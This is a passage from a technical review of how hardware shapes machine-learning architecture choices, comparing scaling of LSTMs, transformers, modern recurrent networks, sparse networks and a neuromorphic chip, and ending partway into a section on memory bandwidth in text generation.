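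A design can also overtake a more efficient rival as compute increases. Suppose the design with an exponent of 0.055 is only half as efficient as its rival at 10¹⁷ operations. It draws level at about 2 × 10²⁰ and is 2.7 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A research group that stopped at 10²⁰ operations would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small tests but would be worth using at scale.

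By the same arithmetic, if a neglected design's exponent is slightly worse than the transformer's, a large advantage in a small experiment will shrink as compute grows.

### How much the LSTM result can support

The LSTM performed much worse than the transformer for the same number of operations, so the transformer's better fit to GPUs can't fully explain why it replaced the LSTM. That fit probably did make the replacement faster and more complete.

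The size of the gap is much less certain, partly because the LSTM baseline is narrow. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because earlier research favoured it at this size, and their two-layer version did worse at every scale. But the recurrent layer in the largest LSTM has only about 1.2 million weights, compared with about 16 million outside the vocabulary table in the largest transformer. About 19.3 million of that LSTM's 20.5 million weights are in its vocabulary table, which holds 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. Training also sent error signals back through only 32 tokens of text in the LSTM, while the transformer processed 128 at a time.

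Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs nearly 10¹⁸ operations to get within 2.5 of the floor, but the largest LSTM used only about 10¹⁷, based on 40 tokens per weight and the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate much further to reach recent models. They extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, tens of thousands of times beyond their largest runs, to estimate the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The current version of their paper gives a 3,360-fold gain, including a factor of 352 from the change from LSTMs to early transformers. Their earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gave 6,930-fold. The result is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured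 losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

Unequal tuning is harder to correct. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. Something similar happened with optimisers. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently bad at training transformers, until one group found settings that nearly closed the gap.

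Hardware can affect a comparison at equal compute because chips that train transformers quickly also let researchers run more experiments to tune transformers. Counting operations removes the chip's speed from the final training runs, but the design that suited the chips has still had more years of improvement.

### Modern recurrent networks

Newer recurrent networks do much better than the LSTM, which suggests that its weakness does not come from recurrence in general.

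Most of them use a linear update. The network multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another, and both quantities depend only on the current token. A GPU can combine linear updates in any grouping, so it merges neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 4,096 tokens takes 12 rounds of merging instead of 4,096 sequential steps. The state is usually a matrix, which holds far more than the LSTM's single list of numbers. This family includes state-space models such as Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, which was redesigned to suit the GPU's matrix units.

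The largest comparison is by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, and the version they tested uses linear updates throughout. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10²² operations per run. At every compute budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer.

The exponents were almost the same. With 22 training tokens per weight, close to the most efficient ratio for transformers, the transformer's exponent was 0.050 and xLSTM's was 0.047. With 550 tokens per weight, they were 0.049 and 0.047. Beck and colleagues fitted these curves without subtracting a floor, so the values are not comparable with the 0.093 above. The 0.003 difference at 22 tokens per weight may just be fitting error, but if it is real, xLSTM's advantage would halve over a 100,000-fold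 increase in compute.

Beck and colleagues attribute the lower loss to model size, because the same compute budget can train a larger xLSTM than transformer. The xLSTM's recurrent step takes fewer operations than attention, especially on long texts. At a given size, the two designs learn about equally well, since the best model of either design at each budget falls close to the same line relating loss to model size. Many scaling studies would miss the difference in operations because the standard formula for training compute (six operations per weight per token) leaves out attention.

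Several things might favour xLSTM in this study. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the team trained both designs with settings derived from an earlier xLSTM model. The transformer was the dense Llama 2 design from 2023, and the team compared only loss, not performance on tasks.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid with a transformer at a scale closer to commercial use. They started with Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with linear recurrent layers and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens,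 a gain of about 2.

The benefit was uneven across tasks. After the main stage of training, the hybrid was better than the transformer at mathematics and science questions but worse at code. After a second stage on selected data, it led in every area of the main test suite but only matched the transformer on two of the four tests that the developers had held back.

In smaller, fully controlled runs, Merrill and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the scaling exponents of transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids. The gain therefore looks like a roughly constant factor.

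The hybrid also trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early tests, so it has almost no hardware penalty on current GPUs and doesn't need new hardware to be efficient. The architecture is no longer neglected, since companies have built models that mix attention with recurrence, including Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H.

### Nonlinear recurrence

Nonlinear RNNs, such as the original LSTM, are a better candidate for a design that hardware has held back. They pass their state through a curved function at every step, which prevents the GPU from merging updates in pairs, so training has to go through the text one token at a time.

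In return, these networks can do things that many faster designs cannot. One is state tracking, such as following a long series of swaps among five objects. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences unless it writes out intermediate steps. A nonlinear RNN can, because it updates its state after every swap. Some linear networks can too, including the version that Merrill and colleagues used, so the ability does not require a slow design.

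*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why GPUs run nonlinear recurrence poorly. A GPU divides each matrix multiplication among many separate processors. In an RNN, each step's output is the next step's input, but the pieces of that output end up on different processors from the ones that need them. The GPU therefore has to write the state to its main memory and read it back at every token. According to the energy figures in the previous section, this takes more energy than any other way of storing a number the chip is about to reuse.

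Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way around the problem in software. Their team at Apple treats the whole text as one large system of equations, with the state at every token as an unknown:

1. Guess all the states at once.
2. Replace each curved update with a straight-line approximation near the guess. The result is a linear recurrence, which the GPU can solve in parallel.
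3. Use the solution as a better guess, and repeat.

Three repetitions were enough for the networks they tested. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as simple step-by-step processing and made it practical to train nonlinear RNNs with about 7 billion weights. They compared these RNNs with a transformer and Mamba-2 by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better).

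| Model with about 7 billion weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| Modified LSTM | 9.16 |
| Modified GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the hardware lottery idea. A software change removed most of a very large speed penalty, and the neglected designs were slightly better than this transformer but worse than a linear recurrent network, with no sign of a tenfold gain.

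Recurrence may not explain the RNNs' lead, though, because they included extra components from Mamba that the transformer lacked. Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the RNNs to make the equations manageable. In an ordinary LSTM, every number in the state can influence every other at each step, but in the modified version each number influences only itself, and other layers mix them. Mishra and colleagues argue that this simplification removes much of what makes nonlinear recurrence powerful.

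Mishra and colleagues also argue that nonlinear RNNs have done badly at language because their states are too small, not because they are nonlinear. Their design, M²RNN, keeps the nonlinearity but stores the state as a matrix, which gives the network more memory and turns each step into a dense matrix multiplication that suits a GPU. In hybrids with 7 billion weights, it lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with a leading linear recurrent layer, with a state one-third as large. The steps still run in sequence, so they recommend using the layer sparingly, and report that even one layer captures most of the accuracy gain.

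M²RNN is another example of researchers changing a neglected design to fit the GPU. Nobody has shown how a large language model built entirely from unsimplified nonlinear layers would perform, because training one on GPUs is so slow. A chip that kept the state beside the arithmetic units could make that test practical. The results so far suggest a useful improvement on some tasks but give little reason to expect a large gain in general efficiency.

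### Does architecture change the exponent?

For several years, most researchers believed that a new architecture shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues reported this across several kinds of task in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues found a similar result for machine translation in 2022. The LSTM was the main exception. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers scaled better than LSTMs because they made more use of long contexts, and Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper curve in speech modelling.

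Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that exponents are so stable because general features of current language models fix them: softmax determines how loss falls with training time, the crowding of many features into a limited width determines how it falls with width, and the averaging of many similar layers determines how it falls with depth. In their theory, details of the architecture and data affect only the coefficients. If they are right, most new architectures can offer only a constant gain. But their argument covers current large language models, and two of its three mechanisms depend on specific parts of the transformer. A network without those parts might follow a different law, and Liu and Gore suggest looking for better classes of model.

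The evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists several earlier studies. In one, networks that simulate forces between atoms had different exponents depending on whether the design built in physical symmetries. In another, the ranking of ten language-model architectures changed with scale. In a third, which compared optimisers, separate fits for each method were unstable, and assuming a shared exponent gave better predictions. Any claim that two exponents are equal calls for caution, because a difference small enough to be lost in the fitting error can still matter over a long extrapolation.

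The strongest recent evidence for a changed exponent comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They start training with a shallower transformer and add layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later. Before comparing architectures, they found the best training settings for each one at each scale, which many earlier studies did not do.

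At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model. A much larger model, trained with eight times as much compute as any run used in the fit, matched the predicted curve, with a 1.8-fold advantage at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵. Even a simple change to a standard transformer, which normalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal, gave a 1.25-fold advantage at 10²⁰ and a slightly better exponent.

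They also report that their large model matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 from 2020 using about one-twentieth of the compute. Most of that reduction cannot come from growth. If the 1.8-fold advantage carries over to the benchmark they used, a standard transformer trained with the same modern data and methods would have been about 11 times as efficient as the GPT-3 model.

The result shows that design choices can change the exponent, which weakens the older view. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden jump, because the projected gain grows by only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ operations, and the projection goes more than 8,000 times beyond the largest model tested. The method also uses ordinary transformer layers, and its advantage holds when measured in hours as well as in operations. GPUs can already run it, so the incumbent architecture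 would benefit here too.

As another exception, Gundlach and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that better ways of scaling mixture-of-experts models may also give gains that grow with compute.

### Fitting transformers to a particular chip

The studies above remove hardware from the comparison. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included it in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*. They looked for the most accurate language model that NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a chip made for robots and vehicles, could run within a time limit.

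Researchers measured the speed of 1,942 candidate architectures and trained 170 of them on 10 billion tokens each. They used the trained models to fit a formula that predicts loss from an architecture's dimensions. They predicted running time with a roofline model, in which the slower of arithmetic and memory access determines the time.

Together, the formula and the roofline model predict the loss and speed of any architecture in the search, including untrained ones. The best design ran at the same speed as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and had 19% lower perplexity on a standard test.

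The best design depended on which resource was scarce. Sun and colleagues worked out separate solutions for reading a prompt and for generating text, with limits on time, memory or both. A mixture of experts, for example, saves time when memory bandwidth is the limit, because each token uses only a few of its blocks of weights. But the device has to store every block, which is a disadvantage when memory capacity is the limit. The balance of width and depth also matters, because doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the weights the chip must fetch, while doubling its depth only doubles them.

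This is direct evidence that hardware affects which architecture is best, at least among closely related ones. It also suggests that if a new chip made memory much faster relative to arithmetic, engineers could repeat the search and find a transformer better suited to that chip within days, judging by how long Sun and colleagues say their method takes.

The search finds the best transformer for a given chip, but it cannot show whether a neglected architecture would do better on that chip or a different one. Every candidate was a transformer, and they differed only in depth, width, the size of the feed-forward step, the memory used by attention and the share of experts active at once. The loss formula covers only those five dimensions, so it cannot predict the loss of a nonlinear RNN or a network with scattered zeros. The roofline model describes a chip only by its peak arithmetic rate and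 memory bandwidth, so it leaves out any gain from skipping zeros or updating a state without moving it.

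## Measurements on chips: sparse and event-driven networks

Engineers can often set many of a network's weights to zero with little loss of quality. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip that skipped every zero could in principle run a network with 90% zeros ten times as fast. GPUs mostly cannot skip zeros that are scattered through the network, a pattern called unstructured sparsity. Sparse networks are therefore the clearest candidate for an architecture that new hardware could make far more efficient.

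The advantage seems real but modest. For language models, published results suggest that perfect skipping would improve on what GPUs can already do by a factor of about 1.4 to 3. The gain would be smaller if mixture-of-experts models, a coarse form of sparsity that GPUs run well, already provide part of it.

### Why scattered zeros help a GPU so little

If 90% of the weights in a matrix are zeros in random places, the program has to record where the other weights belong. Storing a 16-bit position beside each remaining 16-bit weight doubles the space that weight takes, so the matrix shrinks fivefold instead of tenfold. At 50% zeros, the positions use up the whole saving. A bitmap, which uses one bit for each place in the matrix to show whether the weight there is zero, shrinks the matrix about 6.2-fold at 90% zeros and 1.8-fold at 50%.

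Reading the inputs is also inefficient. The inputs that a sparse row's non-zero weights multiply are scattered through memory. GPUs read memory in contiguous chunks, so a program that uses only one number from each chunk wastes most of what it reads. Some rows also have more non-zero weights than others, which leaves some of the chip's processors idle while others finish.

The biggest loss is in the Tensor Cores, which can skip a block of weights only if every weight in it is zero. When 90% of the weights are zero, at random positions, about 19% of 4 × 4 blocks are all zeros. For a 16 × 16 block, the chance is about 2 in a trillion. The program can use the GPU's ordinary cores instead, but on the A100 their peak rate is 16 times lower, so a tenth of the work takes 1.6 times as long as the full dense multiplication on the Tensor Cores. About 94% of the weights would have to be zero for the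 ordinary cores to match the dense multiplication's speed, even if keeping track of the nonzero weights' positions took no time.

In practice, the threshold is higher. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a layer from a small Llama model with 95% zeros and found that the computation was still far too slow when the zeros were scattered.

Compression alone can help when a GPU generates text for a single user, because the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes Flash-LLM, a program that loads compressed weights, rebuilds the dense blocks on the chip, including the zeros, and multiplies them on the Tensor Cores. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. A later program, SpInfer, compresses the weights with bitmaps.

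*Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning a finished language model beyond about 50% zeros usually damages its quality. It also reports that no earlier GPU program beat dense multiplication at that level, and that its own program is the first to do so on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. The program runs individual multiplications up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, another sparse program. Its speedup over dense multiplication cannot be much more than 1.8-fold when fetching 16-bit weights is the limit, because a bitmap is already the most compact way to record random zeros at 50%.

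### Patterns that suit GPUs

NVIDIA supports a restricted pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Each remaining weight's place in its group takes only two bits to record, memory reads stay regular, and the Tensor Cores can skip half the multiplications. But the zeros have to be evenly spread, and zeros beyond 50% bring no further gain.

Block sparsity allows many more zeros but groups the remaining weights into square blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* reports the speed of layers that combine a small dense component with a sparse matrix containing 95% zeros. These layers ran 1.49 times as fast as ordinary dense ones with 16 × 16 blocks, 1.87 times as fast with 32 × 32 blocks, and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks. The researchers placed the blocks at random, so the test measured only speed. Larger blocks leave less freedom to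 choose which weights to keep, which may reduce quality.

### What sparsity is worth

The first scaling law for sparse transformers trained on very large datasets came from Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models with 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5% zeros. Training started with a dense network, and the program gradually removed the smallest weights between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through. They fitted the results with

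L = (a_S(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) × (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c

where S is the share of zeros, N is the number of non-zero weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are fitted constants. S changes only the coefficient of the model-size term and leaves the exponents alone. Sparsity therefore gives about the same gain at every model size.

The next table shows how much larger a dense language model has to be to match a sparse one with the same number of non-zero weights.

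| Share of zeros | Zeros anywhere | Fixed number of zeros in every 4 weights | Fixed number of zeros in every 8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59× | 1.56× | 1.67× |
| 75% | 2.16× | 1.62× | 1.81× |
| 87.5% | 2.63× | not tested | not tested |

At 50% zeros, the 2:4 pattern is about as good as scattered zeros. The higher figure for groups of eight is probably noise, because it comes from fewer runs. At 75%, restricting the pattern loses most of the additional gain, so a chip that accepted zeros anywhere would be useful mainly above 50%.

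These gains apply to running a finished model. Sparsity helps less in training, because the network starts out dense. By Frantar and colleagues' formula, training a 75% sparse model takes 2.125 times as many operations as training a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, even on a chip that skips every zero as soon as it appears. A dense model that performs as well as the sparse one needs 2.16 times as many weights, and training it takes almost the same number of operations as training the sparse model.

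| Cost relative to an equally good dense model | Chip skips every zero | Chip processes every zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 75% sparse model | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Running it | 0.46 | 1.85 |

A chip that processes every zero does four times the necessary work when running the model, a hardware penalty of 4. This penalty outweighs the 2.16-fold gain, so the better design looks worse. Removing the penalty would roughly halve the work needed for inference but hardly change the work needed for training.

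In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from training runs of up to 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. They tried more than 80 pruning schedules and found that the final loss depended on the average number of weights during training. With equal compute, sparse and dense training produced equally good models, but the sparse ones ended up smaller. The compute figures are theoretical because the software still multiplied by the zeros.

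Hardware also affects when sparsity is worth using. In Frantar and colleagues' language-model fits, a 50% sparse model became the best choice for its size once training reached a certain length. That length was less than three times the usual optimum for a dense model if the chip skipped zeros during training, and about 70 times the optimum if it didn't.

Larger claims sometimes depend on unequal comparisons. Cerebras, which builds chips that support zeros scattered among a model's weights, reported in 2022 that a pruned language model matched a dense one about five times its size. Frantar and colleagues point out that the pruned model was trained on more than five times as much data as the dense one.

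Later work also found a roughly constant gain. *Q-Sparse* (2024) gives a scaling law for language models in which many activations (the numbers passed between layers) are zero, and the exponent is again the same at every level of sparsity. Making an existing model sparse may get harder as training runs get longer. *CAST* (2025) reports that, in retraining tests with patterns like 2:4, models trained on more tokens per weight needed much more data to recover their original performance.

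### Sparse training when data is scarce

The largest reported gains come from training on limited data. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 500 models on up to 2.6 billion distinct tokens, repeating the data up to 16 times. They kept the share of weights set to zero constant, but periodically removed the smallest weights and added new connections at random, so the set of active weights changed during training. Sparse models gained more from repeated data than dense ones did.

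According to the fitted scaling law, a sparse model can match the best possible dense model using 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens, for example, the sparse model needs about 0.68 billion non-zero weights, while the dense model needs 2.6 billion.

New hardware would account for only part of that eightfold saving. The best sparse model in this example has about 60% zeros, so a chip that processes all the zeros does 2.5 times as much work as one that skips them. Without skipping, the saving is 3.2-fold, which a GPU can already achieve.

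The comparison also favours sparsity because Wu and colleagues set the target at the lowest loss any dense model can reach on the data. Near that minimum, large amounts of extra compute barely improve a dense model, so it could need far less compute if the target loss were slightly higher. Their results for 13 billion and 130 billion tokens are extrapolated from much smaller datasets.

The result could still become important if developers run short of text. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of high-quality human data grows about 3% a year, while the amount used for training has been growing about fourfold. Their law predicts that the most efficient share of zeros rises from about 60% to 70% with more data. Sparsity again changes the law's constants but not its main exponents.

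### Networks that are almost entirely zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They wanted networks that people could understand, and they traced how the models performed a few simple programming tasks. But the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as dense models of similar ability.

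Part of that penalty comes from an immature method: many neurons stopped contributing during training, and Gao and colleagues expect better software to help. Skipping the zeros might also remove much of the penalty, but a chip would need to remove nearly all of it to match dense networks. Training is especially difficult because the program used dense calculations to decide how to adjust the weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from models designed for interpretability, and it is more pessimistic than the results at 50% to 87.5% zeros suggest.

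### Measured speedups from skipping zeros

CPUs handle scattered zeros better than GPUs do because they depend less on large, regular blocks of work. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports how fast a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights ran on a CPU using DeepSparse, software that skips zeros. The last column shows what the speedup would be if running time fell in proportion to the number of non-zero weights.

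| Share of zeros | Measured speedup | Ideal speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 70% | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| 80% | 3.3× | 5.0× |
| 90% | about 4× | 10× |

The gap widens because some of the work involves no sparse weights. A speedup of 4 at 90% zeros fits Amdahl's law if about a sixth of the original running time stays the same. The baseline is the dense model on the same CPU, so the speedup does not show that a CPU can compete with a GPU. Most of the sparsity levels in the table are also above the 50% that pruned language models usually tolerate.

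Small networks can do much better. The Next Platform's *Reimagining Accelerators with Sparsity at the Core* describes a test by Numenta, which develops sparse networks. Numenta ran a three-layer speech-recognition network with zeros in both its weights and its activations on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The sparse network ran more than ten times as fast as the dense one. More copies of the smaller network also fit on the chip, and 20 copies together processed 51 times as many words per second as the fastest dense arrangement.

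These are the company's own figures for a tiny network that fits entirely on the chip. A large language model would not fit. Even with the tiny network, each copy ran more slowly when 20 shared the chip, probably because of the extra data traffic.

### Sparse activations on ordinary GPUs

Better software has begun to make scattered zeros useful on standard GPUs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at NVIDIA and the research company Sakana AI worked on the activations in the transformer's feed-forward step.

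In a modern feed-forward step, the first matrix multiplication produces a gate value for each of thousands of internal neurons for a given token. If a neuron's gate value is zero, the neuron has no effect on that token, and the program can skip its weights in the next two multiplications. Cetin and colleagues used an activation function that sets negative values to exactly zero, and added a small penalty for non-zero activations during training. More than 99% of the activations became zero, with little effect on test performance.

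Earlier software had trouble using these zeros because it first had to search the complete output for non-zero values and pack them together. GPUs compute a matrix in separate tiles, so this required another pass through memory. The new program packs each tile's non-zero values as soon as it computes them. For training, it also sends rows with unusually many non-zero values to the Tensor Cores as dense rows.

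The largest measured speedups were 20.5% for running the model forwards and 21.9% for training. The benefit grew with model size among the models tested, which had up to a few billion weights.

A rough calculation shows why 99% zeros made the model only 1.2 times as fast. Cetin and colleagues say that feed-forward steps account for over 80% of the operations in larger transformers. The gate takes a third of the feed-forward operations, and the program has to compute it in full to find out which neurons are inactive. If the other two-thirds shrink by 99%, the model's total falls by about 53%. Perfect skipping would then make the model 2.1 times as fast, so a better chip could improve on the measured speed by at most another factor of about 1.8.

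The calculation assumes running time is proportional to the number of operations. If a chip could predict which neurons are inactive without computing the gate, the maximum speedup would rise to 4.8x.

### Mixture of experts

GPUs already run one very sparse kind of network efficiently. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward step with many separate ones, called experts, and a small router network chooses a few of them for each token. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts, about 97% of the expert weights are idle for that token.

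The GPU groups the tokens assigned to each expert and processes them together. Each expert is dense, so this is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the GPU doesn't need to track the positions of scattered weights. Idle experts still take up memory, though larger GPU racks later made this easier to accommodate. Removing individual weights, by contrast, saves memory as well as arithmetic.

Mixture-of-experts models have reached much larger sizes than the models in most experiments with scattered zeros. *SMELT* (2026) describes models with about 85%, 95% and 97% sparsity and up to 54 billion weights outside the vocabulary table. The largest language model in Frantar and colleagues' study had 2.3 billion weights before pruning. The *SMELT* models also loop, running some layers more than once. At comparable compute, the looped design reached a lower loss than its baseline at every size and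 sparsity tested.

High sparsity in general is therefore no longer neglected. GPUs still do poorly with fine-grained sparsity, which selects individual weights or neurons. If the gain from mixture of experts also grows with compute, as some recent work suggests, the constant gain from fine-grained sparsity will matter less at larger scale.

### A language model on Intel's Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips use two ideas from the brain: they keep memory beside the processing units, and they do most of their work only when a signal arrives. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. The cores exchange messages only for non-zero values and automatically skip multiplications by zero weights. Loihi 2 is a digital chip, unlike memristor chips, which compute with electrical resistance.

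In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on the Loihi 2 chip. The model is "MatMul-free": every large weight matrix contains only the values −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a shared scale, so the chip can replace multiplications with additions and subtractions. A simple recurrent state replaces attention, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text.

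The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. For comparison, they ran two transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small member of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family that draws up to 15 watts. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| | MatMul-free, 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | Llama-style, 400 million weights, Jetson | Qwen2.5, 500 million weights, Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text (tokens per second) | 41.5 | 12.8–15.2 | 12.6–15.4 |
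| Energy per generated token (millijoules) | 405 | 719–1,200 | 785–1,200 |
| Reading a prompt (tokens per second) | 6,632 | 849–3,153 | 627–3,861 |
| Energy per prompt token (millijoules) | 3.7 | 6.8–11.7 | 4.4–17.9 |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson and used between a third and a little over half as much energy per token. Its lead in reading prompts was smaller at the text lengths that suited the Jetson best. When generating on 1,000-token texts, the 24 chips together drew more power than the Jetson running the Llama-style model (about 17 watts versus about 11), so they saved energy by finishing sooner.

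The model scored low, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where random guessing would give about 33%. A transformer of the same size from the original MatMul-free study scored 41.1%, and the Qwen model scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues think better training could bring the MatMul-free model up to a similar level, but did not test this. In a GPU simulation, converting the model to the chip's integer arithmetic caused no loss of quality.

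Several differences make the hardware comparison less clear. The Jetson models used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used smaller integers. The team also did not put the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers on the Loihi chips, and estimated that the output layer would need seven more chips. The same MatMul-free model used about 24 times as much energy per generated token on an H100 as on Loihi 2. But the H100 was serving a single user and generated only about 13 tokens per second, roughly as slow as the Jetson, so it was probably idle most of the time. Data centres avoid this by processing many users' requests together.

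Sparsity explains little of the result. Only about 35% of the weights were zeros, so skipping them could speed up the arithmetic by at most a factor of 1.5. Most of the benefit probably came from local memory, simple weights and the fixed-size recurrent state. The experiment is better evidence for changing the memory system than for skipping zeros.

It also shows how inaccurate an estimate from a small prototype can be. The team estimated from a test of one block on one chip that generating a token would take 59 millijoules, but measured 405 millijoules on 24 chips, almost seven times as much. The team expects further optimisation to close much of the gap.

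At about 15 million weights per chip, the largest Loihi 2 system, with 1,152 chips, could hold fewer than 18 billion weights. Wider layers would also have to be split across chips. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026), more recent work from Intel, shows why that could be difficult. Messages between cores can become the bottleneck, and with a simple rectangular layout, running time grows faster than the size of the layer, though careful placement avoids the extra growth. The paper measured single layers and an optimisation program on one chip, and did not test a larger language model.

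### The gain left for new hardware

The gain left for a new chip is the gain from perfect skipping divided by the gain that GPUs already provide.

| Kind of sparsity | With perfect skipping | Already available on GPUs | Left for new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% scattered zero weights, inference | 2.16× | 1.56× (2:4 pattern) | 1.4× |
| 87.5% scattered zero weights, inference | 2.63× | 1.56× (2:4 pattern) | 1.7× |
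| Over 99% zero activations, inference | 2.1× | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| 60% zero weights, training on scarce data | 8× | 3.2× | 2.5× |

Combining 87.5% zero weights with sparse activations would leave a factor of about 3, if the two gains multiply. That assumption is optimistic, because pruning may remove weights from the same neurons that sparse activations would skip.

The effect of mixture of experts also depends on whether the gains multiply. Frantar and colleagues describe mixture of experts as complementary to weight sparsity. If the gains multiply fully, it provides the same benefit on the old chip and the new one, and the last column does not change.

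Suppose instead that the two methods exploit the same redundancy, so a developer can benefit from only one. The fair comparison is then with whichever method works better on a GPU. If a mixture of experts gives an assumed twofold gain over a dense model, 87.5% zero weights leave a factor of 2.63 ÷ 2, or about 1.3. If it gives an assumed fourfold gain, neither form of inference sparsity in the table keeps an advantage, while training on scarce data keeps a factor of 2. Some overlap seems likely, because improvements to transformers have often given much less together than their separate gains would suggest.

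All these estimates assume that the new chip skips zeros with no overhead and otherwise matches the GPU, that gains from small models carry over to large ones, and that GPUs do not improve. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* describes Coruscant, a proposed extension to the Tensor Core for scattered zeros, so GPU makers could adopt zero-skipping too. Even the combined factor of 3 would equal only one year of progress at threefold annual growth.

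## Memory: measurements and design studies

The Loihi 2 experiment suggested that where a chip stores its weights may matter more than whether it skips zeros. Better memory could make text generation for a single user several times as fast, but transformers would get most of the benefit. Very large lookup tables, the neglected design with the best evidence here, already run well on GPUs.

### Why memory limits text generation

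A transformer can process a prompt all at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To generate one token for one user, the chip fetches every weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition.

A chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, must read 70 GB from memory for each token. If it reads 8,000 GB per second, it can produce at most 8,000 ÷ 70, or about 114, tokens per second. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a recent GPU performs 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, so the arithmetic units could produce about 16,000 tokens per second. At 114 tokens per second, they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

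Models can run well below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. NVIDIA's small L4 chip reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the CPU spends launching many small programs on the GPU, which faster memory would not reduce.

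### Serving many users, and training

When a chip serves many users together, it can fetch each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. If it only had to read weights, total output in the example would grow in proportion to the number of users until about 140, when arithmetic speed would become the limit.

But the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results that attention needs from every earlier token. Each user needs a separate cache, which grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights needs a cache of 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. The next table adds these caches to the example.

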